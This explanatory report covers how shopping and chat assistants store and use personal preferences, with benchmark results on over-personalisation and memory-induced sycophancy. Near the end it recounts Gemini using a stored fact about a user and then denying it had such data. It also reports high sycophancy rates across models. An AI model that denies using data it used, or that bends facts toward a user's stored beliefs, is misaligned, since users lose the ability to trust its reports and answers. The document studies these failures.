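But if the woman buys a large shirt for her sister, the purchase counts towards her own profile unless she excludes it. Amazon's *Improve Your Recommendations* explains how to do this by switching off "Use this item for recommendations" next to the gift. Few shoppers are likely to do this for every present. When someone orders an unusual size, the assistant could quickly ask "Is this for you?" so that they don't have to change the setting themselves.

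### How a shop estimates a clothing size

To recommend a size, a shop has to estimate how big the customer is and how the garment fits. It can't just repeat the size the customer last bought, because one brand's medium may be another's large. In *A Hierarchical Bayesian Model for Size Recommendation in Fashion*, Guigourès, Ho and colleagues (2018) explain how they did this for the online retailer Zalando.

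Their model uses the customer, the product, the size and one of three outcomes for each order: the customer kept the item, returned it as too small, or returned it as too big. It ignores returns for other reasons. The expected size in an order is

μ = μ_C + μ_A + η

where μ_C is the person's usual size, μ_A is an offset for the product, and η depends on the outcome. For items the customer kept, η is 0. For items returned as too small it is around −1, since the customer probably ordered about one size below the right one, and for items returned as too big it is around +1.

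Suppose small is 1, medium 2, large 3 and extra large 4. The woman orders her club's shirt in medium and returns it as too small. Then 2 = μ_C + μ_A − 1, so μ_C + μ_A = 3, and she probably needs a large in this shirt. From the return alone, the shop can't tell whether she is bigger than it thought or the shirt runs small. If she has kept mediums from other brands, and other customers have returned this shirt as too small, the model attributes most of the difference to the shirt. The shop then recommends the size she is most likely to keep.

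Shared accounts complicate this, so Guigourès and colleagues allow for up to four people per account. They give each person a bell curve of likely sizes and add the curves together, weighting each by the chance that the order is for that person. For example, 70% of an account's orders might be for a woman who wears medium and 30% for her brother, who wears extra large. If sizes are numbered from 1 for small, a single average would be 0.7 × 2 + 0.3 × 4 = 2.6, which is closest to large and fits neither of them. With separate curves, the shop recommends medium, which is right for her but wrong when she buys for her brother.

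The method needs a lot of data to work well. Guigourès and colleagues tested it on 14.5 million purchases of adult shoes by 3 million customers, and it became reasonably accurate only when it made no recommendation for many of the purchases. When they also excluded purchases where the model's estimates for the customer or product were too uncertain, accuracy improved slightly, but the model covered only 13% of purchases.

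Candeias and colleagues' newer system for Farfetch learned from about 3.2 million clothing purchases from 2022. Its first suggestion matched the size customers bought and kept 56.4% of the time, compared with 32.8% for a simple rule based on the most common size in past purchases. One of its top two suggestions was right 81.5% of the time. First-suggestion accuracy fell to 50.5% on accounts that had bought clothes for more than one gender, perhaps because several people shared them. A shop with fewer brands and size systems might do better than Farfetch.

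Adding customers' reasons for returning items to the best model's data raised its accuracy by only 1.2 percentage points. Adding the items people had put in their shopping bag, whether or not they bought them, raised accuracy by about four points and let Farfetch recommend sizes to 24.5% more users.

Amazon groups customers who have similar sizes and fit preferences, and products that fit alike. It then considers which sizes similar customers bought and kept, along with size charts and reviews. For children, it allows for growth. Amazon says that customers are more likely to buy and keep an item when it recommends a size. Like the 60% figure for Rufus, this may reflect differences between the customers, so it doesn't show how accurate the recommendations are.

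Reviews can show why something fitted badly. *Personalization Matters* (2026), a research project on shopping assistants, used a language model to turn people's Amazon fashion reviews into profiles. Its published prompt tells the model to take likes from reviews with four or five stars and dislikes from those with one to three, and to note sizes and fit. The model must look for patterns across several reviews and write "Not specified" where it finds no evidence. A similar rule might have prevented ChatGPT from saving "User likes Nirvana" to its memory.

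The shop also learns about the shirt from a review that complains of tight shoulders, which helps every later customer. It can work out how large or small a shirt runs from other people's returns and reviews. This matters for privacy because the woman could state her usual size once and get a recommendation adjusted to the shirt without the shop consulting her order history.

### Connected accounts

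An inbox covers much more of a person's life than one shop's records, since it holds receipts from many shops along with travel bookings and letters. Google's Personal Intelligence lets Gemini use this material from apps the user chooses to connect, and none are connected by default. If she asks for restaurants near her hotel on an upcoming trip, Gemini searches her e-mail for the hotel booking and looks for past restaurant reservations to work out what she likes. ChatGPT can also use connected apps such as Gmail, depending on the user's plan and region.

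Choosing which apps to connect gives users only limited control over which data they share. Google's *About personalization with Connected Apps* lists Gmail, Calendar, Drive, Chat, Meet and several other services under a single entry, Google Workspace. Someone who connects Workspace so that Gemini can find a hotel booking also connects her documents and chat messages. Google Wallet can include payment methods and information about linked financial accounts. Google also uses "insights" drawn from connected data, and warns that the data may touch on race, religion or health.

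Some of the information is about people who never agreed to its use. Google says it uses connected data for insights about the user's relationships and the "people in your world". Her contacts include these people's addresses and birthdays. Her brother can't switch off Gemini's access to the e-mails he sent her.

Google keeps adding sources of personal data. On 23 November 2026, it let users connect Wallet, Drive and their Gemini chats to AI Mode, its conversational search (Stein, 2026, *A more tailored Google Search that’s uniquely yours*). A month earlier, Google had clarified that it could use connected data to personalise advertisements, according to Sood (2026, *Google makes a privacy policy exception to use your Gmail and Photos*).

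Google has been fairly open about how Gemini misreads these accounts. Besides the user whose heavy metal tickets were a present for a brother, Venkatachary describes these errors:

- Gemini recommends the next book in a series because the user bought the first one, although the user returned it the following day.
- A household shares one account for a service such as YouTube, and Gemini treats a relative's interests as the user's own.
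- It suggests an anniversary dinner with a partner from whom the user has separated.
- It mistakes a mother for a grandmother, or a sibling for a friend.
- It treats an application deadline as past when it is still to come.

Gemini can also overlook corrections and rely too heavily on one interest, which Google calls "tunnel vision". Builders can use Google's list to decide what to test for, but they can't estimate how many users will be affected because Google doesn't say how often any of these errors occur.

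Most of the errors arise because a record of an event is weak evidence of a person's tastes. To infer from a receipt for a novel that the user likes the author, Gemini has to assume that she kept the book, bought it for herself, enjoyed it and would still like another. Even if each assumption were right 90% of the time, independently of the others, all four would hold only about 66% of the time (0.9⁴), though the real odds differ from book to book.

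Wider access can fix some of these mistakes. The refund notice for the returned book may be in the same inbox as the receipt, and a calendar might show that the brother's birthday fell in the week of the concert. This is a serious argument for connecting more accounts, but it depends on Gemini finding the right message, and Google acknowledges that Gemini may not retrieve everything relevant.

Other mistakes get worse with more data. Google gives the example of a user with hundreds of photos from a golf course. Gemini might conclude that he loves golf, when he is actually there because he loves his son. More photos would make the wrong conclusion look more certain, but he could correct it in one sentence.

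A builder can therefore use the weaker sources to suggest an answer and let the user confirm it. For the shirt, the assistant might say, "You ordered a medium last August. Is this one for you, and is that still your size?" Answering takes her less effort than filling in a form and gives the assistant a stated preference instead of a guess. The sources compare as follows.

| Source | Accuracy | User awareness | Default setting | Typical error |
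|---|---|---|---|---|
| Instructions, requests and forms | High when entered, then declines with age | High at first, though users may forget old entries | Empty until the user adds something | An old size or diet still counts as current |
| Saved memories | In the study of 2,050, 77% stated or paraphrased and 9% weakly supported or unsupported | Limited, as ChatGPT stores most without a request but usually lists them in settings | On in ChatGPT, except in the EU | A request for similar bands becomes "User likes Nirvana" |
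| Background synthesis | 71% to 83% on OpenAI's own tests in 2026 | Low, as the summary changes and can omit details | Varies by product and region | Outdated or wrongly combined details |
| Purchase history | Good on what someone ordered, weaker on why; 56% for Farfetch's first guess at a size | Customers expect a shop to keep orders, but perhaps not to add talk at home | On for signed-in US customers of Alexa for Shopping | A gift counts as the buyer's own taste |
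| Connected accounts | Google gives no error rates | Users know which apps they linked, but not everything in them | Off in Google's Personal Intelligence | A returned item counts as owned, or a household as one person |

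## Using a stored preference in an answer

When the woman in the shirt example asks for a shirt, the assistant's software can put everything it has stored about her in the context window, select the notes that resemble her request, or let the model search the notes itself. The model then has to use the notes that help and ignore the rest. The newest tests suggest that ignoring the unhelpful notes is harder.

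### A fixed summary before every conversation

The simplest method is to keep one short text about the user and place it in front of every conversation. Pulipaka, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *PersistBench*, write the model's input as

p = [M ‖ q]

where M is the full set of notes, q is the user's request, and ‖ means that the software joins the two texts. Going by instructions that outsiders have extracted from assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude, they think most products work this way. Products change quickly, though, and OpenAI's help page now describes a more selective process.

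A fixed summary puts every note in the model's input, so the system doesn't need a search that might miss one. This helps with vague requests. "Plan my weekend" doesn't resemble any particular note, but a good answer may depend on the user's diet, budget and bad knee.

The summary has to be short because the company pays for the model to read it with every request. *Personalize-then-Store* (Kim et al., 2026) simulated 20 people using assistants for a little over two years, and their chat histories averaged 634,000 tokens. Ten notes of 20 tokens each would take up 200 tokens.

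A person or program must decide what to keep in memory, and the right choice differs between users. In one example, Alice works on her recipes for months but asks only one-off questions about travel, while Bob is planning a honeymoon and rarely cooks. A memory that treats both users alike wastes space on Alice's travel questions and may lose Bob's honeymoon plans. Skipping the one-off chats helped a lot when the software was told in advance which they were, but only a little when it had to identify them itself.

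A fixed summary also exposes more information than a request needs. When the woman asked for a shirt, the summary would include her diet and, if the assistant had stored it, her illness. Those details can influence the answer or end up in an e-mail that the assistant drafts to somebody else.

### Retrieving the notes closest to a request

Instead of sending every note, the software can look for the ones that resemble the request. It uses a second model to turn each note into a vector, a list of numbers that represents its meaning, and does the same with the request when it arrives. It then compares the request's vector q with each note's vector m, usually by cosine similarity:

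cos(q, m) = (q · m) / (‖q‖ ‖m‖)

To get q · m, the software multiplies the matching numbers in the two lists and adds up the results. ‖q‖ is the length of the vector q, the square root of the sum of its squared numbers. Dividing q · m by both lengths makes the result depend only on the vectors' directions. A result of 1 means they point the same way, and 0 means they are at right angles.

Real vectors have hundreds or thousands of numbers with no obvious meaning. Suppose instead there are only three, which stand for clothing, football and food. The request for a football shirt is q = (4, 3, 0), with length √(16 + 9) = 5.

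| Note | Vector | Cosine similarity |
|---|---|---|
| She wears a medium shirt | (1, 0, 0) | 4 / (5 × 1) = 0.8 |
| Her sister wears a large shirt | (2, 0, 0) | 8 / (5 × 2) = 0.8 |
| She supports the city club | (0, 1, 0) | 3 / (5 × 1) = 0.6 |
| She is vegetarian | (0, 0, 1) | 0 / (5 × 1) = 0 |

If the software takes the top two notes, the model gets two shirt sizes but not the football club. If it takes every note scoring above 0.5, the model gets all three, but still has to work out whose size to use. A real system would probably score the two sizes slightly differently, but that difference wouldn't show who the shirt is for, because the scores only measure similarity to the request.

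An assistant can compare a request with its stored notes and give the model only those that seem relevant. This takes little computation, and the model reads less text than it would with a long summary. It also exposes less personal information, since a note about the user's diet stays in storage when the request isn't about food. But the software can miss a note that matters. For example, a request for a Thai dish may not look much like a note about a peanut allergy.

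A memory system can also fetch irrelevant notes. Hu, Long and colleagues (2026) found in *OP-Bench* that several systems returned plenty of notes for questions unrelated to the user, although most of the notes scored low. The systems seem built to return the closest notes they have rather than nothing. The results were worse for questions that only looked related to a user's interests. One system fetched notes with an average similarity of around 80%, all of which the model should have ignored.

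### Searching connected accounts

A connected inbox is too large to summarise in a few lines, and a single comparison often won't find what the user needs, so Google's Gemini searches in several steps. In the earlier example of restaurants near a user's hotel, it has to find the booking first to get the hotel's location. It can then check when her flight arrives and which places she has saved.

Google's "context packing" then picks out and combines the useful pieces, finding some of them by comparing vectors, as above. Venkatachary doesn't explain how the software decides what to leave out, so outsiders can't tell how often it drops something important.

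Using stored preferences takes time, so Google tries to separate general questions, which it answers quickly, from personal ones. Users may see the word "Personalizing" while they wait for a personal answer, and with some models they can press "Answer now" to shorten the wait.

Searching an account can find details missing from a summary, such as the tyre size of the family car. A summary exposes a few facts to the model every time, whereas a search leaves most of the inbox unread but may expose whole messages, including what other people wrote. A developer can combine the methods, for example by keeping an allergy in a fixed summary and looking up hotel bookings only when the user mentions a trip.

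### Whether models follow the preferences they have

A model may not act on a preference even when it is in the context window. *Do LLMs Recognize Your Preferences?* (Zhao, Hong and colleagues, 2025) tested this with PrefEval, a set of 1,000 preferences, each paired with a request where a generic answer would probably conflict with the preference. For example, a user who dislikes jazz later asks what to do in New Orleans. The user states each preference outright in one version, reveals it by choosing between options in another, and mentions it in passing in a third. The researchers inserted up to 100,000 tokens of unrelated conversation between the preference and the request. A language model marked the answers, and a manual check of 200 marks found that 5% were wrong.

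When ten exchanges, about 3,000 tokens, separated a plainly stated preference from the request, most of the models followed the preference less than 10% of the time. On restaurant requests, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro each followed it 7% of the time, and OpenAI's o1-preview 50%. Adding a sentence that reminded the model to consider the user's preferences raised these scores to 45%, 91% and 98% respectively, so the models could evidently find the preference but often didn't use it without a reminder.

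With the reminder, o1-preview still reached 98% at 300 exchanges, but Claude and Gemini stayed at 5% or below. Fetching the most similar earlier exchanges and repeating them next to the request worked best for most models. The reminder also led some models to invent preferences or refuse to answer for lack of information.

These models are now long out of date. Feng, Ma and Chersoni (2026), in *Know It, Act on It*, ran a newer test in which they checked recall and action separately. They fed chats from 50 fictional users, with 1,000 preferences between them, into 16 memory systems. For each preference they asked a direct question, such as "Do I have any seasonal allergies?", and in a separate session made a request to which the allergy mattered, such as planning a spring picnic. They then calculated

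utilisation rate = preferences recalled and acted on / preferences recalled

Claude 4.6 Sonnet, which had the whole chat history in its context window, recalled 99.3% of the preferences that users had stated plainly. It was also the best at acting on what it recalled, but did so only about two thirds of the time. It recalled 49.0% of the preferences that had come up incidentally, such as in a request for help with an e-mail that mentioned sneezing.

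A memory system can make a weak model better at using stored preferences. When GPT-4o-mini read the whole history, it acted on 16.3% of the preferences it recalled. That rose to 54.6% when Mem0, a commercial memory system, gave it short extracted facts instead. Models did worst on preferences about health, where mistakes matter most.

Feng and colleagues also examined 722 cases in which the Mem0 system recalled a preference but didn't act on it. They first gave the model the conversation that contained the preference. This fixed 30.7% of the cases, so the search had failed in those. Next they gave it the preference as a plain sentence, such as "This user has a pollen allergy", which fixed another 53.0%. In the remaining 16.2%, the model still didn't use the preference. Storing preferences as plain sentences may be the easiest improvement for builders using a similar system, although a stronger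 model might need less help. The users and chats were artificial, and real histories are messier.

### Knowing when a preference applies

Like OpenAI's own tests of ChatGPT's memory, these two can't detect over-personalisation. *How Does Personalized Memory Shape LLM Behavior?* (2026) suggests judging whether a preference belongs in an answer by how likely the user would be to think of it herself. A fondness for Sichuan food has no bearing on a question about the weather. It might come to mind when she orders dinner, but she could happily eat something else. If she is vegetarian, that would always come to mind. A list of notes that gives both preferences the same weight leaves the model to work out when each one matters.

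In *BenchPreS*, Yoon, Hong and colleagues (2026) gave ten models users' preferences, such as a humorous tone, emojis or a nickname, and asked for formal messages to people such as a tax official or a bank's loan officer. Every model could recall all the preferences. Some models applied these preferences to the formal messages, describing a tenant's rental history in the voice of a comedian or signing a message to an insurance agent "Rambo".

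In tests by Yoon and colleagues, Gemini 3 Pro applied 88.7% of the preferences that suited the message and 86.5% of those that didn't. GPT-5.2 applied 87.3% of the suitable preferences and 41.0% of the unsuitable ones. Telling the models to use only suitable preferences cut the share of unsuitable ones they applied to 12.8% for Gemini and 21.5% for GPT-5.2, and both still applied most of the suitable ones. The tests left out borderline cases, so they show only how well the instruction works when it is clear whether a preference suits the message.

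Preferences about what to recommend look harder to control. *PairPref* (Lu, Wu and Zhang, 2026) tested eight recent models, including Claude Opus 5 and GPT-6 Astra, on 1,227 pairs of situations. Within each pair, the preference and the request stay the same, but the preference should guide the answer in only one situation. For example, a user who drinks only hand-poured coffee asks what to order at a market. She can afford it in one situation, but in the other her wristband has only enough credit for coffee from the self-serve urn.

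When the models chose from four ready-made replies, Claude Opus 5 got both situations right in 66.4% of pairs and GPT-6 Astra in 57.9%. When they wrote their own answers, Claude fell to 9.3% and GPT-6 Astra to 17.9%, and no model exceeded 18.3%. Depending on the model, they used the preference in both situations in 71% to 92% of pairs. Claude picked the right coffee from the list each time, but when it wrote its own answer, it told the user with little credit to skip the urn and visit another shop later. A stricter instruction raised GPT-6 Astra's success only to 26.8%.

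These scores may be too harsh. Lu and colleagues left out pairs in which the model hedged with an answer such as "Choose X if alone, but Y if with company", which many users would find helpful. They also used an automatic grader to mark the written answers. Even so, the gap between choosing an answer and writing one is large, so a multiple-choice test can make an assistant look much safer than it is.

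The results also show a limit of retrieval. A classifier that was given only the preference and the request recommended using the preference in both situations for 99.4% of pairs, because neither input differed between the situations. Cosine similarity between a note and a request also leaves out the situation, so the builder has to give the assistant the circumstances as well, such as who the shirt is for.

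### Over-personalisation

Google gives several examples of Gemini's "tunnel vision". A user who likes coffee shops asks for help planning a trip to Australia and gets an itinerary built around coffee shops. Another asks what socks to buy, and Gemini considers only running socks because she has a marathon coming up. Gemini may also keep mentioning that a user is a software engineer because of an e-mail about his job.

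All three facts are true, so correcting the stored data wouldn't help. The runner also needs socks for work. Some over-personalised answers, like the Australian coffee tour, are easy to spot. The answer about socks is worse in one respect, because it looks complete, so she may not notice that Gemini left out every other kind.

Hu and colleagues measured the overuse of stored preferences and personal details with 1,700 questions based on 20 people's long conversations. They checked the answers for irrelevant personal details, too much agreement with the user, and a tendency to return to the same interests across different questions. Adding memory lowered models' scores by 26.2% to 61.1%. On questions unrelated to the user, GPT-4o-mini scored 99.9 out of 100 without memory and between 38.0 and 77.6 with it.

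High scores without memory are expected, since a model that knows nothing about the user can't bring up her hobbies. Among the memory systems, plain retrieval of earlier conversation did the least damage. Systems that built elaborate profiles usually did more, although one of them was also the best at recalling facts. A company that chooses a memory system on recall alone could therefore easily pick one that overuses what it stores.

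### Irrelevant notes and memory-induced sycophancy

PersistBench is the most thorough test so far of whether models use stored notes where they shouldn't. Pulipaka and colleagues wrote 500 cases, each with one request and a list of 4 to 16 notes about a fictional user. In 200 cases, the notes come from one part of the user's life and should not affect an answer about another. Another 200 test for sycophancy, the tendency to tell users what they want to hear at the expense of accuracy. In these, the request calls for an objective answer, but the notes record the user's beliefs or identity. The last 100 cases require the notes, so a model can't do well by ignoring them all.

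The researchers gave each of 18 models the notes in a fixed list and had another model grade the answers. For the first two groups, they generated three answers per case and counted the case as failed if any answer misused the notes.

| Model | Used irrelevant notes | Sycophantic | Failed to use helpful notes |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 4.0% | 59.0% | 23.0% |
| GPT-4o | 13.0% | 88.0% | 53.0% |
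| Claude Opus 4.5 | 18.0% | 87.5% | 2.0% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 59.5% | 100.0% | 4.0% |
| Grok 4 | 86.0% | 100.0% | 5.0% |
| Median of all 18 models | 53.0% | 97.8% | 16.5% |

GPT-4o rarely used irrelevant stored notes, but it also missed more than half of the helpful ones. Claude Opus 4.5 used nearly all the helpful notes and misused far fewer than Gemini or Grok, so a model can use helpful notes and still be selective. No model came close to solving the sycophancy cases.

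These results don't show that assistants misuse memory in half of everyday conversations, because Pulipaka and colleagues used an automatic search to find combinations of notes and requests that made models fail, then kept those that also made other models fail. Counting the worst of three answers raises the rates further. If each answer independently had a 22% chance of failing, about 53% of cases would fail (1 − 0.78³). The scores are more useful for comparing models, and human judges ranked eight of the models in much the same order as the automatic grader did. All 18 models are at least about a year old.

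The researchers then tried to fix the problem by filtering the notes. Raising the required cosine similarity from 0 to 0.6 cut irrelevant use from 50% to 0% and sycophancy from 88% to 14%, but failures to use helpful notes rose from 20% to 97%. Letting another model choose the notes cut irrelevant use from 50% to 31% and raised failures to use helpful notes from 19% to 27%, but barely reduced sycophancy.

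An easier remedy is to keep all the notes and sort them under headings such as health, family and schedule. *Mitigating Over-Personalization in LLMs via Structured Memory* (Hannoon, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) tested this with seven models on the same cases. When the sorting model could add headings, the models' use of irrelevant notes fell by an average of 8.8 percentage points, and they used helpful notes slightly more often. The gain was modest but took very little effort. Sycophancy stayed at around 95%.

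The way assistants write their notes may contribute to sycophancy. In *Recalling Too Well*, Bensal, Magnuson and colleagues (2026) created conversations in which a user holds a mistaken belief, and later asked the model a question on the subject. They counted how often a model that had been right without context switched to the user's wrong answer. On moral questions, GPT-5.2 switched 5.7% of the time when it could read the old conversation and 41.2% of the time when it got only Mem0's notes on that conversation.

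This is probably because the notes keep the user's claim and drop the assistant's objection. When the user accepted the correction during the conversation, the rate with Mem0 fell from 42.1% to 6.9%. Bensal and colleagues reduced sycophancy by including the assistant's side of the conversation when they extracted notes, or by storing a summary instead of separate facts. The effect was much smaller on science and medical questions. GPT-5.2 switched 1.1% of the time with the old conversation and 2.6% to 3.7% of the time with the three memory systems they tested. The same model's 59% in PersistBench suggests that the results depend heavily on the choice of questions.

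Accurate notes can mislead a model too. In *MemAdapter*, Ning, Meng and colleagues (2026) selected test questions whose notes were true and relevant. Adding the notes cut accuracy from 96.0% to 77.3%, and every answer that changed from right to wrong followed the note. The percentages fit a test of only 75 questions, so the size of the drop is uncertain.

One example is a user who is a cardiologist. If she asks about a new treatment guideline, the assistant can use technical terms and skip the basics. If she prefers treatment A for a patient and the evidence favours B, her profession is no reason to recommend A. A developer could apply the same distinction to other stored notes about a user, letting them change how the assistant explains a fact but not what it reports as true.

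### Silent use, a question or a stated assumption

When the assistant isn't sure that a preference applies, it can use it without saying so, ask the user, or use it and say so. Comparing the expected loss from each option shows when a question is worth the interruption. The numbers below are illustrative and don't come from any study.

Say the assistant is 80% sure that the woman wants a medium. A wrong order costs her 10 minutes, because she has to return the shirt and order another. Answering a question takes 0.25 minutes. Reading "I assumed medium" takes 0.05 minutes, and she catches 95% of errors that way at no further cost. If p is the assistant's certainty, the expected costs are:

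- Silent use: (1 − p) × 10 = 0.2 × 10 = 2.0 minutes
- Asking: 0.25 minutes
- Stating the assumption: 0.05 + (1 − p) × 0.05 × 10 = 0.05 + 0.1 = 0.15 minutes

Silent use is by far the worst option, even though it is right four times out of five. If p is the probability that the assumption is right, silent use beats asking only when (1 − p) × 10 < 0.25, or p is above 97.5%. It beats stating the assumption only when p is above about 99.5%. Asking beats stating the assumption when p is below 60%. The size recommender for Farfetch, whose first suggestion was right 56.4% of the time, would be just inside the range where it should ask.

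Here p is the probability that medium is right for this order, which is lower than the probability that she wears medium. If the assistant is 98% sure of her size and 85% sure that the shirt is for her, p is about 83% (0.98 × 0.85), ignoring the chance that the other person also wears medium. A model that treats every stored preference as applicable, as many did in Lu and colleagues' test, will overestimate p and stay silent too often.

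Changing the assumptions can change the best choice:

| Case, at 80% certainty | Silent use | Asking | Stating |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original example | 2.0 | 0.25 | 0.15 |
| An error costs only 0.2 minutes | 0.04 | 0.25 | 0.052 |
| The user catches only half of the stated errors | 2.0 | 0.25 | 1.05 |
| Uninvited use of sensitive information costs an extra minute | 3.0 | 0.25 | 1.15 |

When a stored preference only sets a size filter that the user can change with a tap, applying it without asking takes the least time. If a wrong filter takes 0.2 minutes to correct and a question takes 0.25 minutes to answer, asking is never worth it, however unsure the assistant is.

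In the third case, at 80% certainty, stating the assumption is better than asking only if she catches more than 90% of the errors. People skim, so the assistant should put the size next to the order button, where she is likely to see it, rather than in the middle of a paragraph. For an expensive order, asking is probably safer.

A question can also save time later if the assistant stores the answer. But people differ in how many questions they will tolerate. According to *Why Bother Me Again?* (2026), they seldom say how they want an assistant to behave. They show it by correcting the assistant or by not objecting when it takes a shortcut. If the woman has confirmed "medium" three times in a row, the assistant can reasonably state it instead of asking.

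Using a sensitive preference risks more than a wrong order. Suppose the assistant has concluded from her e-mail that she is pregnant, and wants to suggest a larger shirt. She may object even if the guess is right, and saying "I assumed you're pregnant" could reveal it to someone looking at her screen. The table adds a crude one-minute penalty for this, but the exact figure hardly matters. Greater certainty reduces the expected time lost to errors but not the penalty, so once the penalty exceeds 0.25 minutes, silent use can't beat asking at any level of certainty.

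The assistant can get the information it needs by asking "Which size would you like?", without mentioning the pregnancy. Google similarly aims for Gemini to avoid making unprompted assumptions about a user's health, though it will discuss the subject if the user brings it up.

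## Telling the user where a preference came from

An assistant that writes "I assumed medium" lets a shopper correct the size but doesn't tell her why it assumed that. If the reason is a shirt she once ordered for her sister, she can fix today's order but may get the same wrong guess next season. To prevent that, she needs the preference's provenance, the record of where and when the assistant learned it.

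A company can tell her in four places. For the football shirt, they would reveal roughly this:

| Where | What she learns about the recommendation |
|---|---|
| Privacy policy | The company may use orders, chats and account details to personalise answers |
| Settings page | The company has stored "wears medium" |
| Label on the answer | A particular order or chat contributed to this answer |
| The assistant's own words | A reason in plain language, which may not be the real one |

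### Policies and settings pages

Companies publish privacy policies partly because the law requires it, and a single policy has to cover every customer. In July 2026 journalists found a shopping assistant mentioned in the privacy policy for Apple's store app before anyone could use it (MacRumors, *Apple Store App Getting AI Shopping Assistant*, 2026). A month later some customers had the assistant, but Apple still hadn't announced it (MacRumors, *Apple Store App Rolling Out 'Early Preview' of New Shopping Assistant*, 2026).

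The 17 November version of Apple's policy lists what the company uses to personalise these chats: account information, device identifiers, carrier information, the chats themselves and, if the customer allows it, location. If the assistant recommends a phone case, the customer can't tell from this list whether the recommendation was based on the phone she owns, something she typed last week, or neither. Apple lets customers stop the app from using their devices and subscriptions for personalisation, but the one setting it describes for the assistant only controls whether Apple may use the chats to improve the assistant. The policy doesn't mention labelling answers to show what information they were based on.

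Google's *Gemini Apps Privacy Notice* (2026) is much longer, listing data that ranges from prompts and uploaded files to call logs and the names of smart home devices. The list is more complete, but it also gives the user more possible explanations for any one answer.

Some Gemini users can see a summary of what Google has stored about them by asking "What do you know about me?", and ChatGPT has a similar summary. Neither summary shows which stored facts influenced a particular answer.

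Google also offers a rough way to check whether personal data affected an answer. A user who gets a personalised answer can select "Try without personalization" to get a new one that doesn't use her data. If the new answer shows shirts from every club, the old one probably relied on something personal, although she won't know which fact. Small differences prove little, because a model's answers vary between attempts anyway.

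### Labels on the answer

ChatGPT's "Sources" list links an answer to stored information. In TechRadar's *After today's big memory upgrade, ChatGPT can now remember conversations* (2026), a writer asked ChatGPT in January 2026 what they had been asking it a year earlier. ChatGPT described a series of questions about Nicolas Winding Refn's films, and the list linked to the old chats. Engadget's *ChatGPT's memory is getting better, especially if you're on the free tier* reports that OpenAI later released "memory sources" alongside GPT-5.5 Instant. The list can also include custom instructions and files, and users can sometimes mark a source as irrelevant.

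OpenAI leaves the list out when a user shares a conversation through a link. This keeps her e-mails private, but a friend who opens the link sees no sign that the recommendation was tailored.

Google's *Save info and reference past chats in Gemini Apps* tells users to look for "Your saved info" among the sources at the bottom of a response. The label "usually" appears when Gemini has used what they saved, but Google warns that Gemini may occasionally display it by mistake. Users therefore can't be certain from the label alone whether Gemini used their saved information.

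In January 2026 Glenn Gabe, a search consultant, noticed small icons for services such as Gmail and Photos in Google's AI Mode. PPC Land's *Google's AI now shows which of your apps it reads* reports that the icons sit next to the passages that draw on each service, and that Gabe could tap them to open the underlying information or photos. This is better than a list at the bottom of the answer, because the user can see which part relied on her account.

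Even a good label shows where information came from but not how the assistant used it. An icon might lead the runner who asked about socks to an e-mail about her marathon, but it wouldn't tell her that Gemini had considered only running socks. A label may also show only the immediate source. If ChatGPT recommends a band because of the saved memory "User likes Nirvana", the list can include that memory without showing that ChatGPT wrote it after the user had only asked for similar bands.

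It is also hard to tell which information affected the answer. The software has an exact record of the text it placed in the context window, but not of which parts made a difference. If it inserts fifty notes before every chat, a label based on that record would have to list all fifty.

A developer could test whether a single note influenced an answer by generating several answers with it and several without it, then comparing them. This is slow and can give the wrong result. If an old order and a saved memory both give the woman's size as medium, removing either one changes nothing, so neither would appear to have had any influence.

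### Why the assistant's own explanation is unreliable

Users can also ask the assistant where a preference came from. When Google launched Personal Intelligence, it promised that users "won't have to guess where an answer comes from". It said Gemini would try to explain what information it had used, and that users could ask if it didn't.

But if the note in its context window is "wears medium", with no source or date, the model can't determine whether the woman typed it or the software took it from a receipt. It could plausibly reply "You mentioned it earlier" in either case. ChatGPT's explanation of Willison's Half Moon Bay sign was true, but he couldn't have distinguished it from a guess just by reading it.

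Models can also lose track of where information came from within a conversation. *Reality Monitoring in Large Language Models* (2026) tested whether six open models from the Gemma 3 and Llama families could tell items they had produced from items from outside. They were almost always right in single trials. After a delay, they did better on outside items than on their own, which reversed the earlier pattern. When the researchers corrected them, the models' confidence no longer matched their accuracy. These models are fairly small, and ChatGPT or Gemini may do better. For preferences, the worrying mistake is treating the model's own earlier suggestion as something the user said.

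Developers may also instruct a model not to name its sources. *Gemini System Prompt*, posted by the GitHub user mkaramuk (2026), is an unconfirmed copy of the text that Google supposedly places before every Gemini chat. Under these instructions, the model must use personal data without citing it and avoid openings such as "Based on" and "Since you". It may name the origin of the data only if the user asks or the data is sensitive. If the text is genuine, Google promised that Gemini would try to explain its sources, then instructed it not to mention most of them unless asked.

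### Gemini and the Alembic question

Late in 2025 the developer JakaJancar asked Gemini a basic programming question, and the answer ended by mentioning that he had previously used Alembic, a database tool. *Developer Discovers Google Gemini Accessing Personal Context Data* recounts that when he asked about this, Gemini denied having access to personal information about him. He opened the "thinking" text, which Gemini generates before it answers, and found the line "I cannot divulge the source of my knowledge or confirm/deny its existence". He titled his post "I caught Google Gemini using my data and then covering it up".

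The line is weak evidence of what Google had told the model to do, even though it reads like a confession. Programmers discussing the post on the forum Hacker News, in a thread copied on frontpage, suggested more innocent explanations. Google may have told Gemini not to mention "user_context", the internal name for the stored data, and the model may have applied that instruction to the data itself. Google may also have wanted to keep personal details out of replies that other people might read.

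Thinking text can also contain made-up details. When one commenter asked Gemini about a rabbit on the lawn, the thinking text described the rabbit's interest in "my lawn", though Gemini has no lawn. The developer wrote in the thread that he hadn't meant to accuse Google of a cover-up, but that Gemini "clearly was" covering something up in this conversation.

Another commenter had got Gemini to print what looked like its stored notes. Each fact came with a date and a quotation from the user, but a separate instruction barred the model from quoting past conversations or using them to justify a response. The commenter couldn't repeat the result, and the model may have made up some of the text. If the text was accurate, Gemini had a good record of where its facts came from but was instructed not to reveal much of it. Storing the source of a preference therefore helps the user only if the developer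 also lets the assistant reveal it.

Google doesn't appear to have replied publicly. This was a single conversation with an older version of Gemini, so it shows that an assistant can use a stored fact and then deny having it, but not how often that happens.

### Whether models can tell what they know from what they guess

The best systematic evidence is about a related skill that an assistant needs to explain itself honestly, which is separating what the user told it from what it made up. Sun, Zhang and Sheng (2026), in *The Personalization Mirage*, gave 12 models three facts about each of 150 fictional people, then asked for six pieces of personalised writing, including a dating profile, a gift suggestion and a description of the person's apartment.

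Another model, Claude Opus 4.7, then checked 143,616 claims in the answers. It accepted claims that appeared in the three facts or followed from them by one common-sense step, and rejected claims that rested on a stereotype or had no basis. It rejected 35% to 49% of the claims, depending on which model wrote the answers. A human annotator who checked 400 of the claims agreed with its verdicts 95% of the time.

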